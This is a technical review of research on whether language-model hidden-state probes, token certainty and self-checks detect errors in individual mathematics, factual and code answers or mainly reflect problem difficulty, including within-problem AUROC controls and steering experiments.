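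However, the models disagreed on about a quarter of the mathematics problems, so difficulty alone does not determine which of them succeeds. Some of these differences may come from errors during the reasoning, which a probe at the end of the question can't detect.

### Separating the problem from the attempt

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tests whether early signals concern the attempt at all. AUROC compares pairs of right and wrong answers. In some pairs both answers are attempts at the same problem, and in the rest they come from different problems. Bulut therefore splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

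AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. "Within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on the rest.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, apply the same control to coding agents and illustrate it with two real programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a score assigns 0.9 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard task, using no information from the attempts themselves. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures makes 100 pairs. A pair earns one point if the success has the higher score and half a point if the scores are tied.

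| Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |

The score gets 90 points out of 100, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Every pair within a task is a tie, so the AUROC within each task is 0.50. In Bulut's formula, λ is 18/100 and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988, which gives the same pooled AUROC, 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

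Adding more tasks makes the pooled AUROC even less informative about individual attempts. Suppose there are fifty easy and fifty hard tasks, with the same success rates and ten attempts at each. The same score still has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but only 900 of the 250,000 pairs come from the same task, so λ is 0.0036. Ranking all 900 correctly would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0018.

Many experiments on probes use one attempt per problem. In that case λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC alone can't show whether a probe has detected anything about the attempt. A researcher can then only check whether the probe adds anything to a good predictor based on the question. With several attempts per problem, the researcher can measure the within-problem AUROC directly.

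### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut first measured how well a score based on difficulty predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each solution's score was the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score showed only whether that attempt had succeeded. Even so, its AUROC was 0.873.

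Published probes of reasoning have AUROCs of roughly 0.79 to 0.95. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, a probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 from the first reasoning step, before any error appeared in the text. Bulut's score does as well as many of these probes without using the text or hidden states of the attempt it is scoring. So the probes' AUROCs alone can't rule out that they detect only problem difficulty.

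Bulut tested this more directly by reconstructing an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted success from the first few tokens of a chain of thought. The new data were 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems by a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to the original experiment's 0.84. Bulut then scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems on which the model's results varied enough. The average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It was also statistically indistinguishable from chance at the nine later points tested, up to 512 tokens.

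The pooled AUROC also fell, to 0.586 after 16 tokens, and stayed near 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. Bulut explains this as an echo of the prompt. The first few hidden states still carry information about the problem, and later ones increasingly reflect the text the model is writing. If the probe had been detecting how the attempt was going, it should have improved as the reasoning continued.

Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed in advance, using Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A baseline predicted success from the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, simple features of the text and which model was answering. Its AUROC was 0.83. Adding 15 summaries of token probabilities and hidden states from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the improvement was not significant.

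*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a looped model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to a baseline of token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153, but the gain was only about 0.05 when the baseline also included features of the question.

That study also paired correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. The probe picked the correct attempt in 71% of 237 pairs, so it was detecting more than the question's difficulty. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens picked the correct attempt in 76%. In 78% of the pairs, the correct attempt gave its final answer later than the incorrect one, and the probe seems to have relied on this difference. A signal can therefore vary between attempts at the same question without containing any information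 that isn't already in the text.

### Certainty about questions and certainty about answers

Token probabilities show the same imbalance. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models of up to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Their main measure of certainty was the gap at each token between the log-probabilities of the most probable and the twentieth most probable next token, averaged over the whole response.

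The right answer had higher certainty than the wrong one in 80.1% of pairs drawn from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs drawn from the same question. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected the weaker same-question result.

Some of this contrast comes from questions that a model always or never solves. These can't be used in same-question comparisons, but they make different questions easier to tell apart. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of questions with different success rates and checked how often average certainty was higher for the question the model solved more often. This was true for 74.0% of pairs across all questions. When they included only questions with both right and wrong answers, it fell to 66.6%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from the average within-question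 AUROC of 0.615.

The two kinds of information also appear at different times. Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens of a response ranked questions by difficulty about as well as longer stretches did, but short openings were almost useless for ranking answers to the same question. Certainty near the end ranked those answers better, with an average within-question AUROC of 0.633 for the tokens of the final answer. A model may start with information about the problem and gain some information about the attempt later. Bulut's test of the first 512 tokens would miss most of the later signal.

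### Whether models represent the same difficulty

If difficulty is public, different models should represent it in similar ways. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, had been for people. The predicted order had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the human order, where 1 is perfect agreement. Probes trained to predict how hard the problems were for language models did substantially worse. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), a probe predicted more uncertainty at higher official difficulty levels in MATH-500, and still more for AIME problems.

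Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, compared four models on the same 497 olympiad problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by the number of tokens Qwen3.5-4B wrote on it, and trained a probe on each model's hidden states to predict that number. The rankings from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.926. They agree partly because all four probes were trained to predict the same quantity, but the result still shows that models from different developers contain information that predicts how long Qwen3.5-4B will reason. Surface features of the problem accounted for about half of the variation in the probes' scores.

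A probe that reads problem difficulty can also appear to detect something else. Ishraq and colleagues tested whether their difficulty probe could predict if a model's correct answer would survive changes to the problem, such as new wording or an added contradiction. On a small set of competition problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.88, since answers to easier problems tended to survive. On problems from MATH, the relation reversed, and the AUROC was 0.35. One explanation is that the changes that affected answers on MATH had been applied more often to easy problems. The result on competition problems is therefore not good evidence that the model represents whether its answer would survive.

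Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, argue that hidden states also represent a difficulty specific to each model. They trained probes to predict each model's success rate on AMC problems before it answered. The probes' predictions correlated with the actual success rates at 0.40 to 0.64, in each case higher than a predictor based on the words in the problem. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes also predicted failures better than human difficulty scores based on students' results.

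This is a good reason to distinguish problems that are hard for people from problems that are hard for a model. But it does not show that the model has privileged knowledge of its own failures, because a probe on another model's hidden states could learn to predict them too. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on mathematics, such probes did as well as probes on the model's own hidden states.

The signal also predicted the model's success less well when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, the signal's correlation with the model's success rate dropped from 0.58 to 0.40, while its correlation with human difficulty stayed at about 0.83. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, including many that it could solve reliably. Longer reasoning lets a model solve some problems that look hard from the question, so the question alone predicts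 the outcome less well.

### Small samples and a small remaining signal

Bulut's null results have limits. The test with rules fixed in advance had only 33 cases in its final evaluation, and its 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so early signals might add a good deal that it was too small to detect. The two models were small and compressed, and could have fewer useful signals than larger ones. The within-problem test is more precise, but it covers one 7-billion-parameter model and 22 problems. Its hidden states came from running saved solutions through a compressed copy of the model, so they may differ slightly from the originals.

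A probe trained on many problems may also learn difficulty because that is the easiest way to reduce its errors, even if the hidden states also contain information about the individual attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden state of every attempt at it, which removes what the attempts share, and trained a new probe on the result. After four tokens, the new probe was still at chance. After 32 tokens, its average within-problem AUROC was 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and at later points it was between 0.52 and 0.54.

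Separate probes for each problem found a much stronger signal in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. The model rarely failed on these three, which account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model sometimes answered with little reasoning. In the third, successes and failures were similar in length, so the probe must have detected some other early difference. Information about an attempt can therefore appear almost immediately, but it did not for most failures in this experiment.

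The early tests also can't detect mistakes that the model makes later in its solution. Bulut makes no claim about probes applied when the model reaches an intermediate answer, but predicts that the same controls would substantially reduce their scores.

### Using difficulty to allocate effort

A signal that reflects only difficulty can still save a lot of computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a success probe for each option in a pool of models and reasoning settings. For each problem x, they then chose the option i with the highest value of

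p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ

where p̂ᵢ(x) is the predicted chance of success, ĉᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in Bulut's formula.) On MATH, the method matched the 92% accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the best accuracy at 37% lower cost.

Zhou and colleagues used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many solutions to generate. They stopped once 32 solutions had passed a threshold, or after 256 in total, so harder problems usually got more attempts. This used 82.4% fewer tokens than always generating 256 solutions and lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. They then gave more weight to answers with high certainty in the last 500 tokens. With both steps, accuracy was 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for an unweighted vote over 256 solutions.

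Knowing that a problem is hard is enough to decide whether to use more computation on it. But choosing among solutions, or stopping one that is going wrong, requires a signal that distinguishes between attempts at the same problem.

### The same controls for factual probes

Factual probes can also rely on difficulty, since a question about an obscure person is harder than one about a celebrity. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how much of the probes' success comes from the question alone. They trained a classifier on the output of a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters), which stores very few facts, to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets.

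A classifier trained on Llama's own hidden states had an AUROC about 0.06 to 0.15 higher than the encoder's on the four datasets compared. The gain was smallest on ParaRel, where some subjects are much easier for the model than others. When Seo and colleagues tested the classifiers on subjects absent from the training data, AUROC on ParaRel fell from 0.83 to 0.58 for the encoder and from 0.89 to 0.70 for the hidden states. Much of the classifiers' original scores had come from recognising the subject, but the advantage of the hidden states doubled to 0.13.

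This control is weaker than comparing two language models. A small encoder may not recognise that a name is famous, while another large model would, so some of the advantage of Llama's hidden states could still come from public information. That would fit the results of Ashuach and colleagues, whose self-probes usually had little advantage over other models' probes until the researchers limited the comparison to questions on which the models disagreed. Kadavath and colleagues' early comparison of two models on trivia likewise found only a small difference specific to each model.

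The answer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared linear probes of hidden states with the best of four predictors based on the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probes improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points on a new set of 784 factual questions, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they improved it by 21 to 25 points on samples from the factual datasets TriviaQA and PopQA. About 81% of the Llama probe's margin over always guessing the more common outcome remained when the probe was trained on one factual dataset and tested on another. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

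In comparisons within a question, Xi and colleagues' trivia probe reached 0.650 on facts, higher than any average Bulut found for mathematics. But Xi and colleagues took their reading just before the answer, while Bulut took it within the first 512 tokens. A fair test would score the frozen trivia probe within each MATH-500 problem, also just before the answer. It would then compare that probe with one on the hidden states of another model processing the same solution.

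## Whether written-out mathematics and code carry a signal of their own errors

A model that could not predict from the question whether it would succeed may still be able to judge its solution afterwards, because checking is often easier than solving. For example, finding the roots of an equation may take a page of work, but substituting a proposed root back into the equation takes one line. The solution may also contain evidence that the question did not, such as a wrong step, a contradiction or signs of hesitation.

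The three views predict different results for finished work. If one confidence signal serves all tasks, a probe trained on one kind of solution should also rank other kinds by correctness, and a probe trained on trivia should rank programs. If each kind of task has its own signal, a probe should work on new examples of its own task and fail on other tasks. If probes detect only difficulty, they should do no better than chance at telling right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

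### Intermediate answers in mathematics

Reasoning models often reach an answer several times in one chain of thought, because they go back to check it or try another method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these intermediate answers to test whether a model's hidden states indicate that it is right. They cut each chain of thought into pieces at phrases such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each piece and compared it with the true one. The researchers trained a small classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece to predict whether the answer was right. The version they selected was often a plain linear probe.

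They tested six open models on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logical reasoning questions. Probes generally did better on mathematics than on logic, and better in larger models. The best AUROC, above 0.9, was for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but it came from only 104 answers to 25 problems. The table shows how well probes transferred in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

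| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss. The probe trained on logic also ranked mathematical answers well, while the mathematics probes did poorly on logic. But even the logic probe reached only 0.67 on logic, so there was little room for the mathematics probes to score lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between the two subjects is unstable. The rankings nevertheless favour a partly shared signal within reasoning over a wholly separate one for each subject.

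The probabilities transferred badly to AIME, probably because the model is right much less often there. The probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 12% of the model's answers to the AIME test problems were right. In the training data, the share was 71% for GSM8K, 77% for MATH and 44% for KnowLogic. A probe trained on any of these sets would tend to predict too many right answers on AIME.

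Calibration was good when the training and test problems came from the same dataset, but a probe can be well calibrated even if it detects very little. On KnowLogic, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe had a calibration error of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.23. Always predicting 0.44, the share of right answers in the training data, would have given a Brier score of about 0.25.

### Judging the answer or the problem

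Each of these AUROCs pools answers to different problems. The MATH test contained 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 problems, about seven for each. Cheng and colleagues found that most chains of thought contain only one distinct answer, which the model repeats. If the same is true here, the answers to most problems are either all right or all wrong. A probe could then score well even if it gave every answer to a problem the same score. Bulut predicted that comparing only answers to the same problem would substantially reduce results of this kind.

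Zhang and colleagues also tested how early the information appears. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower just before the end. They conclude that hidden states carry information about an answer before the model has written it.

However, most pieces begin after the model has given an answer, and the next answer is usually the same, so an early reading may reflect the previous answer. Accuracy is also hard to interpret because about 70% of the answers were right, so always predicting success would have done about as well as the probe did halfway through. The rise near the end is better evidence that the probe responds to the work itself.

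Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no long reasoning training. This probe did much worse on MATH than the probe for the reasoning version, which may mean that learning to write long chains of thought strengthens the signal. But the gap may also be partly due to the size of the training sets. The Instruct probe was trained on at most 1,000 answers, one per problem, while the reasoning probe was trained on 6,259 intermediate answers.

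The researchers then used their probe to decide when the reasoning model should stop. They cut each of its chains of thought on MATH at the first answer to which the probe gave a probability above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens, with an accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% for the full chains. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and left accuracy unchanged. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

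Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about correctness that they fail to use. But a probe that detected only difficulty could produce much of the same saving. It would stop the model at its first answer on easy problems, where that answer is usually right, and let it continue on hard ones. Comparing the probe with a rule that stops after a fixed number of answers can't rule this out, because that rule treats easy and hard problems alike.

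### Asking the model to check its reasoning

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) collected attempts by twelve reasoning models at 586 problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, with up to five attempts per model. Each model then read the problem and its own full reasoning, and predicted whether its answer was right. To compare only attempts at the same problem, the researchers computed an AUROC for each problem and averaged the results.

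The average was 0.512, barely above chance. It was 0.504 on MATH-500, 0.501 on AIME and 0.496 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The models called right and wrong attempts correct at similar rates. If each verdict was a simple yes or no, the AUROC is

AUROC = 1/2 + (share of right attempts called correct − share of wrong attempts called correct) / 2

A score of 0.512 would therefore mean that models approved right attempts only about 2.4 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The probability a model assigns to "yes" may be a better signal than the yes-or-no verdict, since a model could approve two solutions with quite different probabilities.

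The wording of the reasoning predicted success better than the models' verdicts did. Lee and colleagues grouped common three-word sentence openings into seven kinds of move, such as drawing a conclusion, raising a hypothesis or backtracking. They then trained a small network to predict success from the sequence of moves alone, without the mathematics or code. Its average AUROC within problems was 0.701 for complete chains of thought and 0.664 for the first half. Counting sentences that began with "wait" gave 0.60.

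Wrong attempts contained more hypothesising and qualifying overall, but this pattern depended on difficulty. The balance between committing to a line of reasoning and hesitating predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76 on easy problems, but was no better than chance on hard ones (0.48). Hesitation may be a sign of error on easy problems but a normal part of working on hard ones.

These comparisons mix the twelve models, so they are not within-problem AUROCs in the strict sense. The models' styles are distinctive enough that a classifier using the moves and their wording identified which model wrote a chain of thought 80% of the time, so a predictor could score above chance by recognising the better models. Mixing models could also hide some ability to self-check, for instance if weaker models approve their own work more readily than stronger ones. The scores don't measure how well one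 model could rank its own attempts, but they also don't support the idea that a model can find its errors just by rereading its work.

### How a chain of thought raises confidence

A chain of thought can also make a signal worse. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model was asked for a length, and the correct answer was 2 inches. As its reasoning converged on 3 inches, the probability it assigned to this wrong answer rose sharply, above its value without reasoning.

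To test how well several signals rank answers, the researchers discarded the least certain answers first and tracked the error rate among the rest. The prediction rejection ratio compares the resulting improvement with that of a perfect ranking, so a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives results for two 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images.

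| MathVista | Without reasoning | With a prompt to reason | Model trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by probability of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Ranking by stated confidence | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Accuracy rose with reasoning, but the answer's probability became almost useless for finding errors. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the model's commitment to its own text. The reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer is easy to predict whether or not it is right, and its probability mostly measures agreement with the reasoning. Longer chains of thought went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the effect.

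The ranking suffers because some answers gain more confidence than others for reasons unrelated to correctness, whereas an equal increase for every answer would leave their order unchanged. For example, answers that the reasoning mentioned more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

To test the explanation, they took 3,900 questions from another dataset, OK-VQA, on which the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention of it and recalculated the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so explicit mentions caused much of the drop in the score on these questions. On MathVista, masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed steps the solution depended on.

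The same commitment might explain why self-checks failed in *ReasonOps*, where the model rereads a long argument for its answer before judging it. But in Welch and colleagues' experiments, reasoning did not systematically inflate stated confidence. On MathVista, reasoning improved that ranking in one model and worsened it in the other.

Agreement among samples worked best with reasoning, but it gives each question only a single score, the share of samples that match the most common answer. A low score can show that a model is unsure about a question, but not that a particular chain of thought contains an error.

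### Right and wrong programs for the same task

Code is well suited to separating errors from difficulty, because tests can label many programs written for the same task. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a correctness direction in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and one wrong program goes through the odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B assigned this program a higher probability than the correct one, and its stated confidence was no higher for the correct one.

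For each training task, the researchers showed a model a right program and a wrong one, read the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one state from the other. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most. They tested the direction by using it to score four programs for a new task, one right and three wrong, and picking the program with the highest score. A signal that reflected only the task's difficulty would give all four programs the same score, so this method would pick the right one about a quarter of the time.

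On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call on external programming libraries, choosing programs by the direction gave the right one 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% to 41% for the better of two measures of stated confidence and 5% to 6% for the program's probability. On HumanEval, which has shorter problems, the figures were 41% to 61% for the direction and 21% to 37% for probability.

The 5% result points to a problem with the test. The right program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones were failed attempts by other language models. The tested models evidently assign higher probability to other models' code than to the reference solutions. A direction that detected whether a language model had written the program could therefore score well without detecting errors.

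Ribeiro and Devanbu's second test removes this cue. They had each model write ten programs per task and used the direction to rank them. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was right when the direction was fitted on the same benchmark, and how often a randomly picked program was right.

| Model | HumanEval, direction | HumanEval, random | BigCodeBench, direction | BigCodeBench, random |
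|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 41.3% | 38.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen | 85.1% | 64.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 35.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenCoder | 63.6% | 76.9% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

On BigCodeBench, the directions that had worked well in the first test did worse than random choice for all four models. The differences amounted to only a few of the 367 tasks that three stronger models had failed, but the advantage from the first test was gone. On HumanEval, Qwen's result was much better than random choice, but it only equaled the model's success rate when writing a single program at a lower sampling temperature. Few of the comparisons in this test were statistically significant.

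Directions fitted on a small synthetic dataset showed nearly the opposite pattern. On BigCodeBench, two of the four did worse than chance in the first test, but three did better than random choice in the second. The same language model wrote both the right and the wrong programs in the synthetic data, so authorship could not help to separate them. One would expect this pattern if the original directions partly detected who wrote the code, although each synthetic direction was fitted on only five tasks.

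### Programs that differ by a single fault

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested the same four models, varying the method, prompt and data used to find the direction and where they read the hidden state. No combination was best everywhere. The difference of two averages generally beat principal component analysis on both benchmarks. Averaging the hidden states over the whole program worked better on BigCodeBench, while reading only the last token worked better on HumanEval. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, likewise found that the best layer and token for predicting whether code works vary by model.

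Directions fitted on other datasets worked poorly on BigCodeBench. Those fitted on its own tasks picked the right program 52% of the time on average, compared with 35% for those fitted on MBPP+, a set of beginners' programming problems, and 22% for those fitted on synthetic programs, which is slightly below chance. On HumanEval, the corresponding averages were 50%, 43% and 42%.

In the follow-up study, the researchers then tested whether cleaner training pairs would give a better direction. They introduced one small fault into each reference solution, for example by replacing == with != or deleting a statement, and kept only the altered programs that failed the tests. The right and wrong programs in each pair were almost identical, so style and structure could not separate them.

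| Direction fitted on | New single-fault pairs (chance 50%) | One right program in four (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, single faults | 83.3% | 19.6% |
| BigCodeBench, ordinary failed attempts | not tested | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, single faults | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| HumanEval, ordinary failed attempts | not tested | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction was good at separating programs from copies with a single fault in new pairs, but it did worse than chance at choosing among independently written programs. Part of the failure came from the choice of layer, since selecting the layer on the benchmark's own programs raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt.

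A more specific explanation may be that the direction detects odd-looking code. Random edits often produce such code, for example a condition that is always true, while language models' failed attempts usually look natural. On BigCodeBench, the models even assign these attempts a higher probability than the reference solutions. A direction that favoured natural-looking code would then pick the wrong program more often than chance, as this one did.

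Authorship may again explain why the ordinary failed attempts gave a better direction on BigCodeBench, since the single-fault pairs do not contain that cue. But adding faulty programs that a language model had rewritten without changing their behaviour did not improve transfer, which counts against this explanation because the rewriting should have restored some difference in authorship. On HumanEval, the single-fault direction lost only about five points and stayed well above chance, which is better evidence of a signal that responds to faults in the code.

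### Attempts by one model at one problem

The cleanest test compares programs that the same model wrote for the same problem. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, ran it mainly on diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of masked positions and fill in and revise the program over many steps. Ordinary language models write one token after another. The researchers averaged each program's hidden states, fitted a difference-of-averages probe for whether the program passed its tests, and then compared only passing and failing attempts at the same problem.

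The best layer's within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 in six diffusion models. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, it was 0.677 across 448 attempts at 56 problems. These figures are somewhat too high because the follow-up experiments, including the Qwen test, picked the best layer using the same attempts they scored. But neither problem difficulty nor authorship can account for them.

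Some of the signal also remains when the programs look almost the same. In DiffuCoder, one of the diffusion models, the researchers tested the probe on programs with small edits, such as < replaced by <=. It separated edited programs that passed from those that failed with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. Both groups contained the same kind of edits, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting that the code had been edited.

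The probes did no better than the models' own probabilities. In DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of the model's certainty about each token scored 0.838, but the comparison used only 19 problems, too few to make the difference meaningful. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677, below the 0.703 for the program's probability. The hidden states in these models may mostly contain the same information about uncertainty as the token probabilities.

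That seems to conflict with Ribeiro and Devanbu's first test, where probability was right only 5% of the time on BigCodeBench. The two results could both hold if probability is a poor guide when comparing programs by different authors but a better one when comparing a single model's own programs. Their second test partly supports this explanation. On HumanEval, ranking a model's own programs by probability did better than random choice by 16 points for Qwen and 4 points for CodeLlama, but slightly worse than random choice for the other two models.

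### Steering as a repair

Miglani and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction could improve programs as well as rank them. They added the direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states while the model was writing, then ran the programs it produced.

| Change to the hidden states | Passed tests (of 30) | Compiled (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Towards "passing" | 14 | 24 |
| Towards "failing" | 5 | 16 |
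| Random direction | 15 | 22 |
| Towards "passing", only where tokens were still masked | 15 | 25 |

Steering towards "passing" did not help. Steering towards "failing" did much more damage than a random change, partly because it produced programs that did not compile. An earlier set of runs gave a similar result, with success rates of 43.3% without steering, 38.8% towards "passing" and 29.8% towards "failing". The team also trained a separate direction to make known correct programs more probable, but it cut successes from 15 to 5.

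The researchers suggest that a general signal that code is right or wrong is too coarse to repair it. One program may need `<` changed to `<=`, another a missing update, and a third a different algorithm. All three are labeled "failing", but no single vector could contain all the repairs. Damaging a program is easier because almost any disruption will break it.

So the direction may still play a part in how the model assesses its work, even though steering along it didn't improve the code. To test this, researchers would have to check whether steering makes the model revise or reject a program, much as Cheng and colleagues did for backtracking.

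### Finding the faulty lines

A programmer would often rather know which line to check than how likely the whole program is to fail. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained probes to estimate how likely each line and token is to be faulty. To locate the faults in programs that failed their tests, they first asked stronger language models to repair each program with as few changes as possible, then treated the changed parts as faulty. In one program by GPT-4o, the only change was to replace one >= sign.

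GPT-4o failed 953 of 1,775 problems, and the researchers obtained repairs for 546 of the failed programs. Repairs by language models replaced an average of 16% of a program's tokens on HumanEval+ but 46% on LiveCodeBench. A programmer can often fix a fault in more than one place, so the labels are partly a matter of choice.

The researchers measured success with the Brier skill score, which compares a signal's Brier score with that of always predicting the average:

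skill = (p(1 − p) − Brier) / p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of lines that need editing. Skill is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for a constant prediction of p. If 10% of lines needed editing, always predicting 10% would give a Brier score of 0.09, and a signal with a skill of 0.2 would have a Brier score of 0.072.

Probes on a small model achieved a skill of about 0.2 at finding lines that needed editing, even in code written by models many orders of magnitude larger. Some of this skill could come from detecting how difficult the problem was. About 60% of the GPT-4o programs in the final data had passed their tests, so none of their lines needed editing. A probe that only detected which programs were likely to fail would still have some skill on individual lines. Comparing lines within the same failing program would isolate the ability to locate a fault.

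### Whether this is the factual signal

Gros and Devanbu found that a small model can estimate where code it did not write is wrong, so at least some of the evidence is in the text for any capable reader. The word patterns in *ReasonOps* also suggest this. By contrast, Ashuach and colleagues found that part of the signal for facts was specific to the model that would answer.

In mathematics, the best evidence for a link to facts is still Xi and colleagues' trivia probe, which ranked answers to MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.864 without retraining. Zhang and colleagues' probe, trained on mathematics, reached 0.84 on intermediate answers to the same 500 problems. The models differed, so the comparison is rough, but the trivia probe seems to capture much of what a mathematics probe does. Both figures are pooled across problems, so the probes may not be detecting wrong steps.

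For code, the closest thing to a direct test measures transfer from code to ordinary language, rather than the reverse. Gros and Devanbu report that a probe trained only on code showed some signs of detecting errors in ordinary language, provided that they rescaled its probabilities. This would mean that the probe's ranking of answers transferred but not its probability scale, as with the trivia probe on mathematics. The result is consistent with a shared signal that arises when a model reads an answer on any subject.

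Such a signal would probably differ from the features that recognise names, because the signals for code described here depend on a program that already exists. The most likely explanation of the within-problem results is that the model's hidden states encode uncertainty about particular tokens in the program.

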